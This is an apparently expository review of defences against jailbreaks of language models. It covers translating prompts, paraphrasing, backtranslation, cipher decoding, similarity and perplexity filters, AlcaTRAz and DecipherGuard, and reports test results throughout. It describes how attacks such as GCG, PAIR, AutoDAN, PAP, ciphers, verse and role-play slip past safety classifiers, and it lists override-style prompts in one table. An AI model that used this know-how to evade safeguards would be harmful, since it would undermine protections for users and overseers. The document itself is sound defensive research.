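Even an error-free translation can leave the meaning hidden. The Chinese idiom 守株待兔 is a harmless example. China Daily's *Chinese idiom* explains its four characters as "guard", "stump", "wait" and "rabbit". The idiom comes from a fable about a farmer who sees a hare run into a tree stump and die. He stops ploughing and waits by the stump for another, which never comes. An online dictionary entry, *守株待兔*, gives the modern sense as trusting to chance instead of taking the initiative.

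The fable originally made a different point. In Schlager Group's *Han Feizi*, an English extract from the ancient political work that contains the fable, the stump-watchers represent people who want to govern the present by the methods of ancient kings. Han (2024), in *Waiting for a rabbit by the stump*, similarly reads it as advice to keep up with the times.

Suppose a user writes in Chinese that an uncle runs his shop by this idiom, and asks what to tell him. The translator could give the classifier any of three English versions:

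| Translation | What the classifier reads | What the question seems to be about |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "My uncle runs his shop by guarding a stump and waiting for a hare. What should I tell him?" | Hares, or nothing clear |
| Modern sense | "My uncle runs his shop by trusting to luck. What should I tell him?" | A lack of effort |
| Original sense | "My uncle runs his shop by outdated methods. What should I tell him?" | A failure to modernise |

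The classifier should correctly label all three versions safe. But the literal version doesn't show what the user asked, and it would have looked just as innocent if the idiom had stood for something harmful.

The other two versions reveal a subject only because the translator has chosen one. The modern sense is the more likely choice, although nothing in the user's sentence rules out the other. With a less familiar figure of speech, the translator has to guess what the user intends, which is much of what the classifier was supposed to judge. The translator will hide some harmful requests if it favours innocent readings, or make some poems look like threats if it favours suspicious ones. The classifier receives only the chosen version, with no sign that another reading was possible. The target model receives the original text and may interpret it differently.

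Human experts don't follow one rule either. Huang and colleagues asked them whether a translation should keep a culturally specific Chinese term or substitute something familiar. Where the target language had a reasonable equivalent, experts in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Arabic chose the substitute 79% of the time. Experts in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese chose it only 34% of the time. Where no equivalent existed, the first group mostly kept the Chinese term because an improvised description could introduce errors.

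Automatic translators have often failed even with established idioms. For *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had Chinese speakers fluent in English check 900 translations from nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases, mostly by getting the meaning wrong or translating only part of the idiom. Google Translate gave literal translations for 36% of the idioms in social media posts. The systems date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better. However, established idioms are fairly easy cases because dictionaries explain them, unlike metaphors that a user has just invented.

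A filter could run the classifier on both a literal translation and a free one, and block the prompt if either looked unsafe. This would catch some requests that a single translation misses, but the classifier could wrongly flag an innocent text on either translation. If it flagged 3% of innocent texts on each, the filter would block between 3% and 6% of them.

### Testing translation on classical Chinese

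*Obscure but Effective*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that harmful requests in classical Chinese can partly bypass models' safeguards. The researchers translated the classical Chinese into English to make it easier to read and to evaluate it more accurately. A safety filter would translate prompts for much the same reason.

Measuring how much translation helps a filter would require many prompts. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 50 harmful requests get a harmful answer without translation and 15 do with it. The attack success rate falls from 40% to 30%, but the difference is only five requests.

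Such a result would be only suggestive. If translation made no real difference, each changed result would be equally likely to favour the attacker or the defender, and all five would favour the defender one time in 32. The evidence would be weaker still if more than five results had changed, some in the attacker's favour, for example because a bad translation hid something the classifier had caught in the original.

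The tester would also have to choose between translating prompts and translating replies. A harmful reply usually has to state the forbidden content clearly enough for someone to use it, whereas a prompt can allude to it. Translation therefore probably exposes harmful content more easily in replies, and a good result there would be little evidence of how well translation works in input filters.

Success rates alone wouldn't show why the remaining attacks got through. The translation may have lost the harmful content, or the classifier may have misjudged an accurate translation. A developer needs to know which happened more often before deciding whether to improve the translator or the classifier.

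### When the disguise is verse

Researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy found that harmful requests rewritten as poems got past AI models' safeguards surprisingly often, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025).

The translate-then-classify filter described earlier leaves an English poem unchanged, because its router sends English text straight to the classifier. It would translate a Latin poem, probably losing the metre and any rhyme but keeping many of the metaphors. Whether translation helps depends on which features of verse mislead a model. Federico Pierucci, one of the Icaro researchers, told DW that they didn't yet know whether verse form, rhyme or metaphor was mainly responsible. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* found that no single device is necessary, so a translation that removes only metre and rhyme may not be enough.

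Translation accuracy is also less certain for verse. The Galen passages and the medieval Latin letters are prose, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that *YRC-Bench* leaves out metrical poetry, where metaphor and rhyme add further difficulties.

Developers could instead train the classifier to judge a request in whatever style it appears. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, where both prompts in a pair have the same framing or encoding. The style then doesn't indicate the correct label, so the classifier has to learn from the content. More than 74,000 of the source records use framings such as role-play or a claimed educational purpose.

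The same method could in principle pair a harmful poem with a harmless one, or do the same in Latin. It would need writers or models that could produce convincing examples of both, and reviewers who could check that each poem's meaning still matched its label. HaloGuard's developers don't mention verse or classical languages among their examples, and their published results don't show whether the method would work for either.

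## Rewriting the prompt, or inferring the request from the reply

A filter that translates every prompt into English does not change a harmful request already written as an English poem. Paraphrase and round-trip translation can still reword such a request, while the backtranslation defence infers the request from the target model's reply.

### New words for the same request

In the paraphrase defence, a language model rewords the prompt, and the target model answers the reworded version. Round-trip translation works similarly, but rewords the prompt by translating it into another language and back, sometimes through several languages.

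Both methods disrupt disguises that depend on exact wording. An attack called GCG, for example, adds a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. A program has optimised the string to make a particular model comply, and even small changes usually stop it from working. A paraphrase drops or changes the string, which leaves the request undisguised.

Disguises that depend on meaning are harder to remove, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. If a prompt places a request inside a story, the paraphrase tells the same story in other words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) calls such prompts semantic jailbreaks. They read as fluent, ordinary text and contain no short passage whose removal would make them harmless. A harmful poem is probably a mixed case, because paraphrase removes the metre but the paraphraser, like a translator, has to decide what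 each metaphor means.

Round-trip translation loses some of a prompt's meaning, which can help the defender. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to take prompts through three non-Indo-European languages and back into English. The prompts came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent English until the target model answers it. The round trip made the prompts 6 to 7% shorter and cut the number of words outside a list of 3,000 common English words by almost 20%. In one example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving". Yung and colleagues think the target model recognises harm more easily in common words.

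The main tests used Vicuna, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. PAIR's attack success rate fell from 98% to 52% with one intermediate language, and to 26% with the three non-Indo-European ones. The method also stopped 10 to 30% more attacks than several kinds of paraphrase by GPT-4, which sometimes returned the prompt unchanged. Part of the benefit may come from changing the wording at all, rather than from making it clearer, because PAIR had tuned each prompt to the undefended model and any rewriting undoes some of that tuning.

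The loss of meaning also affects legitimate requests. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school maths problems in their original wording, but only 357 after the round trip. Yung and colleagues call this impact low, although it is an 18% drop in correct answers on short, plain questions. The loss would presumably be greater for a question about the wording of an ode.

A developer can avoid this damage by using the rewritten text only to judge the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces some of the prompt's words with synonyms. The system then measures how closely both versions resemble known unsafe prompts, and uses the result to choose how strict the target model's standing instructions should be. A poem could still get through if neither version resembles a known unsafe prompt.

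### Paraphrase on newer models

Recent tests of paraphrasing as a defence are mostly discouraging. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Most of the prompts relied on role-play, assigned characters or hypothetical scenarios, and none targeted a particular defence.

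Semantic smoothing, one of the defences tested, makes seven rewritten copies of each prompt by methods such as paraphrase, translation and summary, then takes a majority vote on the results. Another, self-denoised smoothing, hides 30% of the prompt's words and asks the target model to fill them in. SmoothLLM, an older method, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt. Without any defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, so the table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for only the other two.

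| Defence | Microsoft Phi-4 14B | IBM Granite 4.1 30B | Mean of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 56.0 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38.0 | 49.0 | 15.2 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36.0 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.0 |

The increases under semantic smoothing are small enough to be chance, especially as its test used 200 prompts per model and the undefended test only 100. But the results give no sign that it helped. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this before looking at the data, reasoning that all seven copies would still contain the harmful request and its framing. They expected self-denoised smoothing to fail too, since the visible 70% of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing 30%. It failed on Phi-4 but halved the attack success rate on Granite, a change too large to be chance. Rebuilding a prompt can therefore weaken a semantic disguise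 on some models, though the test does not show why it worked on Granite.

Paraphrasing can also make a model less safe when there is no disguise to remove. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, had six small open models from 2024 paraphrase plainly worded unsafe questions before answering them. The share of questions a model failed to refuse rose for five of the six. It rose from 7.5% to 31.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.1% to 21.0% for Gemma 2 9B.

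The researchers argue that paraphrase often preserves harmful intent. That would explain the lack of improvement, but not a rise. Perhaps the models replaced blunt words with milder ones and were then less likely to refuse. The measure also counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so some of the extra replies may have been confused rather than harmful.

A smaller test found the opposite on the same Llama model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used ten encoded or otherwise obscured prompts and ten role-play prompts. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral 7B the rate rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of only two prompts.

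The two findings on Llama could both be right, since paraphrase may remove a disguise from one prompt and soften the wording of another. But the fall from 45% to 5% may be exaggerated. Niloy and Rahaman scored the replies with a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, and it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In their larger test without defences, it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals as successful attacks. They call their results for defences provisional.

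The drawback for ordinary users is better established. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also measured how accurately the models completed legitimate tasks with and without paraphrasing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without the defence and then with it.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 81 → 64 | 55 → 32 | 80 → 65 |
| Following exact instructions | 75 → 18 | 51 → 19 | 54 → 19 |
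| Multiple-choice health questions | 53 → 12 | 42 → 8 | 49 → 29 |
| Multiple-choice law questions | 31 → 26 | 24 → 8 | 31 → 22 |

Paraphrasing did the most harm to the models' ability to follow exact instructions, probably because a paraphrase can easily drop a detail such as a required format. These small models did their own paraphrasing, and a stronger paraphraser would probably do less damage. Even with a perfect paraphraser, the target model would not see the user's original wording.

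### How the backtranslation defence works

The backtranslation defence avoids this problem because the target model always receives the original prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, built it on the idea that a harmful reply reveals what the user wanted, however well the prompt hid it. The defence works as follows:

1. The target model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a stock refusal and the process ends.
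2. A second model, here called the inferring model, reads the reply without seeing the prompt and guesses what request would have produced it. If several requests fit, its instructions tell it to choose the most harmful.
3. The system checks how well the inferred request fits the reply. If the fit is poor, it discards the inferred request and the user gets the original reply.
4. The target model answers the inferred request.
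5. If the target model refuses the inferred request, the user gets the stock refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original reply from step 1.

Suppose a user asks in verse how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, and the target model replies with advice about salt and cold water. The inferring model might guess that the request was "How do I remove a wine stain from a tablecloth?" The target model answers that question too, so the user receives the first reply unchanged, including any verse in it.

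In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an attack prompt used role-play to ask GPT-3.5 to plan a large theft from an unnamed target. Paraphrasing the prompt kept the role-play, and GPT-3.5 still wrote the plan. The inferring model was given only the plan and produced a short, plain request to steal from a valuable target. GPT-3.5 refused that request, so the user would have got the stock refusal.

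An attacker has less control over this process than over a paraphraser, because the inferring model receives only the target model's reply, while a paraphraser receives the attacker's own words. The stock refusal is the same whichever step produces it, so the attacker cannot tell from it which check stopped the request.

The weakest part of the published version is how it recognises a refusal. It searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and for single words such as "illegal" and "unethical". An accurate answer about which fireworks are illegal would therefore count as a refusal, and the user would get the stock refusal instead. A developer could fix this by having a model decide whether a reply is a refusal.

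### The likelihood threshold

The inferring model sometimes guesses badly. If it guessed a harmful request from a harmless reply, the target model would refuse that request and the user would lose a legitimate answer. The check in step 3 is meant to prevent this by measuring how likely the target model is to write the same reply to the inferred request.

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system calculates the average logarithm of these probabilities over the start of the original reply:

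l = (1/N) × Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Here Oᵢ is the token at position i in the original reply, and S′ is the inferred request. The sum covers the first N tokens of the reply, and Wang and colleagues set N at 150. If l is below a threshold, the system discards the inferred request.

Their threshold was −2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% (e⁻²) per token. To illustrate with invented values, suppose the reply is a bread recipe. If the inferring model guesses "Give me a bread recipe", l might be −0.8, and the system would go on to step 4. If it guesses "How does yeast make alcohol?", l might be −2.6, and the user would get the recipe without any further check.

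Wang and colleagues tested different thresholds with PAIR prompts on Vicuna-13B. They measured answer quality separately, by having GPT-4 rate replies to 80 ordinary prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Setting | Attacks stopped | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Backtranslation without a threshold | 94% | 6.11 |
| Threshold of −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Threshold of −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

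The threshold of −2.0 recovered a third of the lost quality without letting more attacks through. The stricter threshold of −1.0 recovered little more and left some harmful replies unchecked.

If the target model replies in verse to a harmful request disguised as a poem, this step might discard a correct guess at the request. The inferring model may identify the plain request, but plain requests usually get prose answers, so the verse reply could be scored as unlikely. The effect may be modest, because each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, and after a few lines of verse, more verse becomes likely. None of the attacks in the published tests was a poem.

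### Results on models from 2023

The main tests used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and target models from 2023. Besides GCG and PAIR, the attacks included AutoDAN, which evolves long, fluent prompts by a process modelled on natural selection, and PAP, which uses persuasion. The table gives the percentage of requests that did not get a harmful answer, which Wang and colleagues call the defence success rate. It includes the target model's own refusals, so it is above zero even without a defence.

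| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 8 | 92 | 84 | 98 |
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 8 | 76 | 80 | 94 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 4 | 24 | 30 | 96 |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-13B | 40 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 36 | 70 | 78 | 88 |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 20 | 38 | 70 |

The Vicuna results mostly fit the distinction between wording and meaning. Paraphrase stopped 84% of the GCG prompts, which rely on gibberish, but only 30% of the AutoDAN prompts, whose framing survives rewording. Backtranslation stopped 96% of the AutoDAN prompts. The target model also matters, since paraphrase stopped every AutoDAN prompt on Llama 2.

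The scoring was lenient towards the defence, because GPT-4 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. The PAP test used a different scale and counted any reply above the lowest rating as a successful attack, which may be one reason its figures are lower. The results also vary somewhat between runs. A second table in the paper gives 92% instead of 96% for backtranslation against AutoDAN on Vicuna, a difference of two requests.

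Adding one example of a refusal to the prompt takes little compute, and on GPT-3.5 it stopped 98% of PAIR attacks and 90% of PAP attacks, compared with 88% and 70% for backtranslation. But it stopped only 22% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna, so it was much less consistent.

Attackers prepared all the prompts behind these figures without access to the defence, and backtranslation stopped fewer PAIR attacks once the attacker could query the defended system. The threat has also changed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested three well-known fixed role-play prompts on several models. Each prompt got harmful answers to at least 95 of 100 requests from Vicuna, but to at most one from either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so stopping these prompts is now little evidence of a defence's value. Other disguises still work on the same two models. With up to 36 attempts per request, the most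 successful fixed template got a harmful answer for 98 requests from GPT-4o and 60 from Claude Sonnet 4.

### What it costs in quality and time

When backtranslation accepts a reply, the user gets it unchanged. Any real loss of quality must therefore come from refusing legitimate requests, and the quality scores give a rough idea of how often this happened. Let r be the share of ordinary prompts that the defence wrongly refused. If a refusal scores 1 and other replies still average 6.80, then on Vicuna:

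6.80(1 − r) + 1 × r = 6.34

r = 0.46 / 5.80 = 8%

Without the likelihood threshold, the same calculation gives 12%. The true shares would be higher if GPT-4 scored refusals above the minimum, and could be higher or lower because of random variation between runs. Quality fell only from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5 and from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2, which suggests false-refusal rates of 1–2%.

Paraphrasing appears to do less damage in this test, with a score of 6.69 on Vicuna. GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing, which may explain why the damage was much smaller than when weaker models paraphrased their own prompts. A general quality rating may also fail to reflect lost details that ruin a maths problem or a format instruction.

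The next table gives the average time per ordinary prompt, with Vicuna running on a single graphics processor.

| Defence | Seconds per prompt | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.56 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 45.42 | 1.1 |
| Backtranslation with early stopping | 49.86 | 1.2 |
| Backtranslation | 86.91 | 2.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 128.12 | 3.1 |

Early stopping saves time in step 4. The user never sees the answer to the inferred request, so the target model only has to write enough of it to show whether it is refusing. Wang and colleagues stopped generation after 20 tokens, because refusals usually begin with an apology or a similar phrase. This lowered the share of blocked GCG attacks from 98% to 96%.

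Current hardware would reduce the times in seconds, but the ratios are still a useful guide. They don't include the longer wait before any text appears, which a chatbot's users would notice. Many chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, but backtranslation has to hold back the whole reply until the check is complete.

### Two conditions for backtranslation

Backtranslation can work only if the target model refuses the plain version of the request. A model without safety training would answer the inferred request as readily as the original, and the defence would let the harmful reply through.

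Backtranslation relies on the model refusing harmful requests when they are stated plainly, and newer models do this more reliably than Vicuna did. Luo and Han put 100 plain harmful requests to several models, up to five times each. Vicuna gave at least one harmful answer to 58 of the requests, GPT-4o to 7 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 5. Backtranslation's success on Vicuna is therefore a little surprising, although the two tests used different requests and the lenient scoring may have helped.

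The condition may be easier to meet when the disguise is a foreign language, if the inferring model writes its guess in English. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave far fewer unsafe answers in English than in Telugu, so it would be more likely to refuse a Telugu request if it saw the request in English.

The other condition is that the inferring model can read the reply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may fail against attacks that use ciphers. If the target model replies in the same cipher, the inferring model may be unable to tell what the reply is about. A small inferring model could have the same difficulty with replies in Latin or classical Chinese.

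A target model that can write in many languages and styles needs an inferring model that can read them all. A small model may not be good enough, which limits how cheap the defence can be. For Vicuna's replies, however, Vicuna itself, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 all worked well as the inferring model, stopping between 92% and 98% of attacks, so a developer might reasonably choose the cheapest of them.

Even a good inferring model lacks the context in the prompt. If a historian asks for a translation of one of Galen's drug recipes, the reply is an English recipe, and the model may infer that the user asked how to make the drug. Its instruction to choose the most harmful possibility makes this more likely. The likelihood threshold may not filter out the mistake, because the recipe is a plausible answer to that question. A classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together would at least have the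 request for a translation as context.

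## Detecting encodings, templates and annotations

A cipher that defeats the backtranslation defence may still be recognisable by its form. Pattern-based defences can then decode, block or alter the prompt.

### Decoding known encodings

A decoding layer checks whether any part of a prompt fits the rules of an encoding on its list. If it finds a match, it decodes that part and passes the result to the safety classifier. Base64 is one of the easier encodings to find because it uses only 64 characters and a padding sign, in groups of four. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast prompt filter that uses search patterns to find Base64, decodes it and adds the label "DECODED" to the result. The filter's classifier can't detect encoded prompts effectively without this step, because they look similar to harmless ones.

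A pattern match alone is weak evidence that text is encoded. The formula in *Reflex-Guard* matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, including the word "bake". The twelve-letter word "congratulate" is also valid Base64, but it decodes to bytes that don't form readable text. A decoder can therefore try every match and keep only the readable results.

A Caesar cipher, such as ROT13, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. It leaves no unusual characters to search for, so a decoder tries every possible shift and uses a language detector to pick out the result that looks like English. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a desktop processor, the Base64 check took 0.2 milliseconds and the Caesar check took 37, compared with 333 for the safety classifier that followed.

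Safety classifiers rarely detect disguised harmful prompts on their own. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each in 19 transformed versions. Neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher.

A classifier might miss an encoded prompt because it can't read it, or because it reads it but still returns the wrong label. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless plain prompts using the classifier's internal activations, then applied it to the encoded versions. When invisible characters separated the letters, the probe detected harmful content in about 8 of 100 prompts that Llama Guard labelled safe, and in about 7 of 100 that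 WildGuard labelled safe. Better training could fix those errors, since the activations already contained the information needed. The probe was unreliable on the ciphers, so the reason the classifiers missed those prompts is unknown. The classifiers probably couldn't read many of the transformations, because the model underlying Llama Guard couldn't decode 12 of the 19 at all.

The same experiment gives little evidence that either classifier blocks text merely because it looks encoded. In nearly all conditions, the probe found harmful content in the prompts that a classifier blocked. That result depends on a lenient probe setting, and a stricter one would find harmful content in fewer prompts.

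Decoding can also make a filter worse. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a decoding step with several classifiers that protect vision-language models. With Llama Guard 3, attack success was 89 without any defence, 78 with the decoding step and 58 when the step was removed. Llama Guard already blocked many requests disguised as computer code, and the decoder turned them into prose that Llama Guard judged less well. Decoding helped GuardReasoner-VL, where removing the step raised attack success from 71 to 82, and made little difference with two other classifiers. As with literal and free translations, a filter could classify both the original and decoded prompts and block the request if either looked unsafe.

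A decoder can recover only text whose encoding is on its list. Adding an encoding is easy when its rule is public, but each addition takes time and makes the filter more likely to misread ordinary text.

### Comparing a prompt with known ones

A similarity filter keeps a list of known jailbreak prompts and measures how closely a new prompt resembles them. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

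similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Related texts score closer to 1 and unrelated ones closer to 0. The filter flags a prompt if its similarity to any item on the list exceeds a threshold.

Wong and colleagues include a small demonstration with three known prompts and a threshold of 0.5. The table describes their nine test prompts.

| Test prompt | Highest similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
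| Request about explosives | 0.618 | Flagged |
| Instruction to play an AI without ethics | 0.605 | Flagged |
| Instruction to ignore earlier rules | 0.545 | Flagged |
| Request to break into a computer system | 0.323 | Missed |
| Statement that the AI always follows safety guidelines | 0.608 | Wrongly flagged |
| Request for a joke about computers | 0.249 | Passed |
| Question about boiling an egg | 0.240 | Passed |
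| Question about the weather | 0.092 | Passed |
| Request for a cake recipe | 0.092 | Passed |

No threshold would classify all nine correctly. Any threshold low enough to catch the request about breaking into a computer would also flag the harmless statement about safety guidelines, and any threshold high enough to pass that statement would catch only the request about explosives. The statement probably scored so high because two of the three known prompts also concern an AI and its rules.

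Wong and colleagues point out that the method can't flag jailbreak prompts unlike those on its list. A longer list would help against templates that attackers copy from one another, where this kind of filter is most useful. It would help less against a Latin translation of a listed prompt, unless the embedding model represented Latin and English similarly.

A developer can also use the measure in reverse, to find prompts unlike any seen before. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. The filter calculates each prompt's average distance from the ten most similar training examples and sets aside prompts that are farther away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours. When at least 30 of these prompts form a cluster, the filter sends the cluster to human reviewers. It doesn't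 block anything on this basis, which is sensible because prompts on a new but harmless topic would also be far from the training examples.

Detectors that look for unusual prompts can also miss attacks. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that learns from prompts its detector flags as unusual. The detector flagged only 20–60% of the examples in four new kinds of threat, including rewriting in classical Chinese, and none in two others, where harmful content appeared in ordinary prose.

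### Measuring how improbable a text is

A perplexity filter needs no list of known attacks. It measures how improbable a language model finds a text, using this formula:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens in the text, and p is each token's probability given the ones before it, as in backtranslation's likelihood check. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had chosen among ten equally likely tokens each time.

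A perplexity filter can catch random-looking strings, such as those GCG adds to a prompt, because they usually have high perplexity. It tends to miss role-play templates in fluent English, which usually have low perplexity. An English-centred model may also assign high perplexity to harmless passages in Latin or archaic spelling.

Yang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with a threshold of 106. They chose the threshold by a method that limits false alarms on a sample of safe prompts to a small share, such as 1%. The filter stopped only 28.67% of jailbreak prompts, about half as many as Llama Guard. The researchers don't give its false-alarm rate separately, but it follows from their combined score:

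combined score = √(defence success rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The filter's combined score was 45.83%, so:

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.4583² / 0.2867 = 27%

If these figures are right, the filter flagged safe prompts almost as often as jailbreaks. The threshold evidently didn't suit the test's 2,000 safe prompts, and a developer would need to check it on a product's traffic.

The demonstration by Wong and colleagues looks better but covers only four prompts, all in plain English. With a threshold of 90, two harmful prompts scored 101.93 and 122.48, while harmless questions about the capital of France and baking a chocolate cake scored 40.52 and 78.78. The cake question scored almost double the other harmless question, and differences this large between ordinary questions make it hard to set a reliable threshold.

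### AlcaTRAz and its rule tree

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree of rules to break up the form of a jailbreak prompt. It inserts punctuation into every prompt, and the target model answers the altered text. It doesn't detect anything or return a label. The idea is that jailbreaks often depend on precise structure, while an ordinary question remains clear with a few stray marks.

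Each rule specifies a relative position in the prompt, such as a third of the way through, and inserts punctuation before a token, after it or on both sides. For example, `When should I prune roses?` might become `When should [I" prune roses?` The total inserted punctuation can't exceed 60% of the prompt's original length in tokens.

The researchers found the tree by genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. The program started with 50 random trees and tried each on 230 prompts. It kept the best, combined parts of successful trees and changed some parts at random. A judge model scored the target model's answers from 0 (no useful answer) to 10 (full compliance). The search favoured trees that produced low scores with little added text. After 105 generations, or about 1.2 million answers, it returned one tree.

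The researchers then tested that tree on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack and compared it with Llama Guard, RA-LLM (which randomly drops tokens) and Goal Prioritization (which instructs the model to put safety first). Higher scores are worse for harmful prompts and better for harmless ones.

| Defence | Mean score, harmful prompts | Harmful prompts scoring 8–10 | Mean score, harmless questions |
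|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz nearly halved the share of seriously harmful answers and had little effect on harmless questions. But more than a quarter of the harmful prompts still got a seriously harmful answer, and the experiments cover only attackers who don't know about the defence.

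The Llama Guard row is hard to believe. A score of 1.10 means almost no harmless question got an answer, but Yang and colleagues' results imply that Llama Guard flagged only about 0.1% of safe prompts. Reš and colleagues say their result may depend on their implementation. Until someone repeats the test, the table is poor evidence that AlcaTRAz preserves more useful answers than a classifier.

AlcaTRAz did especially well against ciphers, lowering the median score of one cipher attack from 9 to 2. The score may have dropped because punctuation made the encoded text unreadable to the target model, since the judge gives 0 to a reply that fails to answer. Punctuation would presumably make harmless encoded text unreadable too. The harmless test prompts were short factual questions, so the results don't show what happens to a request about the punctuation or line breaks of a poem.

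It is also unclear whether the search was necessary, because the researchers didn't compare the learned tree with the same amount of randomly placed punctuation. They acknowledge that this missing experiment would be decisive.

### Decoding and fine-tuning in DecipherGuard

DecipherGuard combines a decoding layer with a classifier trained on known attacks. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that wanted to protect a customer-service chatbot. It processes a prompt in four steps:

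1. The system tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If this works, it skips to step 4.
2. A language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu. If so, Google's translation service turns it into English.
3. If the prompt isn't in Zulu, the system tries the shifts of a Caesar cipher until the detector reports English.
4. A fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3 labels the result safe or unsafe.

DecipherGuard's detector recognises 75 languages, but the published algorithm translates only Zulu, so the translation results are evidence about that language alone. A Latin prompt would go to the Caesar step, where no shift could turn it into English, and the algorithm doesn't specify what the classifier would then receive.

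The published median delay for the Zulu step is 0.5 milliseconds, but only about 8% of the timed prompts were in Zulu, so the median reflects the time taken by the language check. A user who writes in Zulu would also have to wait for an online translation.

For the fine-tuning, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a large model:

W_new = W + AB

The matrix W holds the model's original weights, which stay fixed. Training changes only the much smaller matrices A and B, which add about 4 million parameters to a model of 8 billion. Training took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

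To test the system, the researchers disguised 1,879 harmful requests in ten ways, producing 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Five of the techniques used templates, three used Base64, Zulu or a Caesar cipher, and two presented the request as computer code. The plain requests and 2,000 safe instructions brought the total to more than 22,000 prompts. Llama Guard flagged 81.64% of the plain harmful requests and 57.48% of the disguised ones.

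### How much the decoding layer adds

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. The table gives the results for DecipherGuard on its test prompts. The last column gives estimates of false alarms, calculated with the combined-score formula above.

| System | Defence success rate | Combined score | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.1% |
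| With decoding | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

Decoding added 18.58 points to the original Llama Guard but only 1.74 to the fine-tuned version. The paper's introduction gives different figures, with 91.67% for fine-tuning alone and 92.09% for the full system, a gain of 0.42 points. The table's figure of 94.05% for the full system is more credible, because the paper gives a combined score of 96.44% throughout, and a defence success rate of 92.09% could produce at most 95.96%, even with no false alarms.

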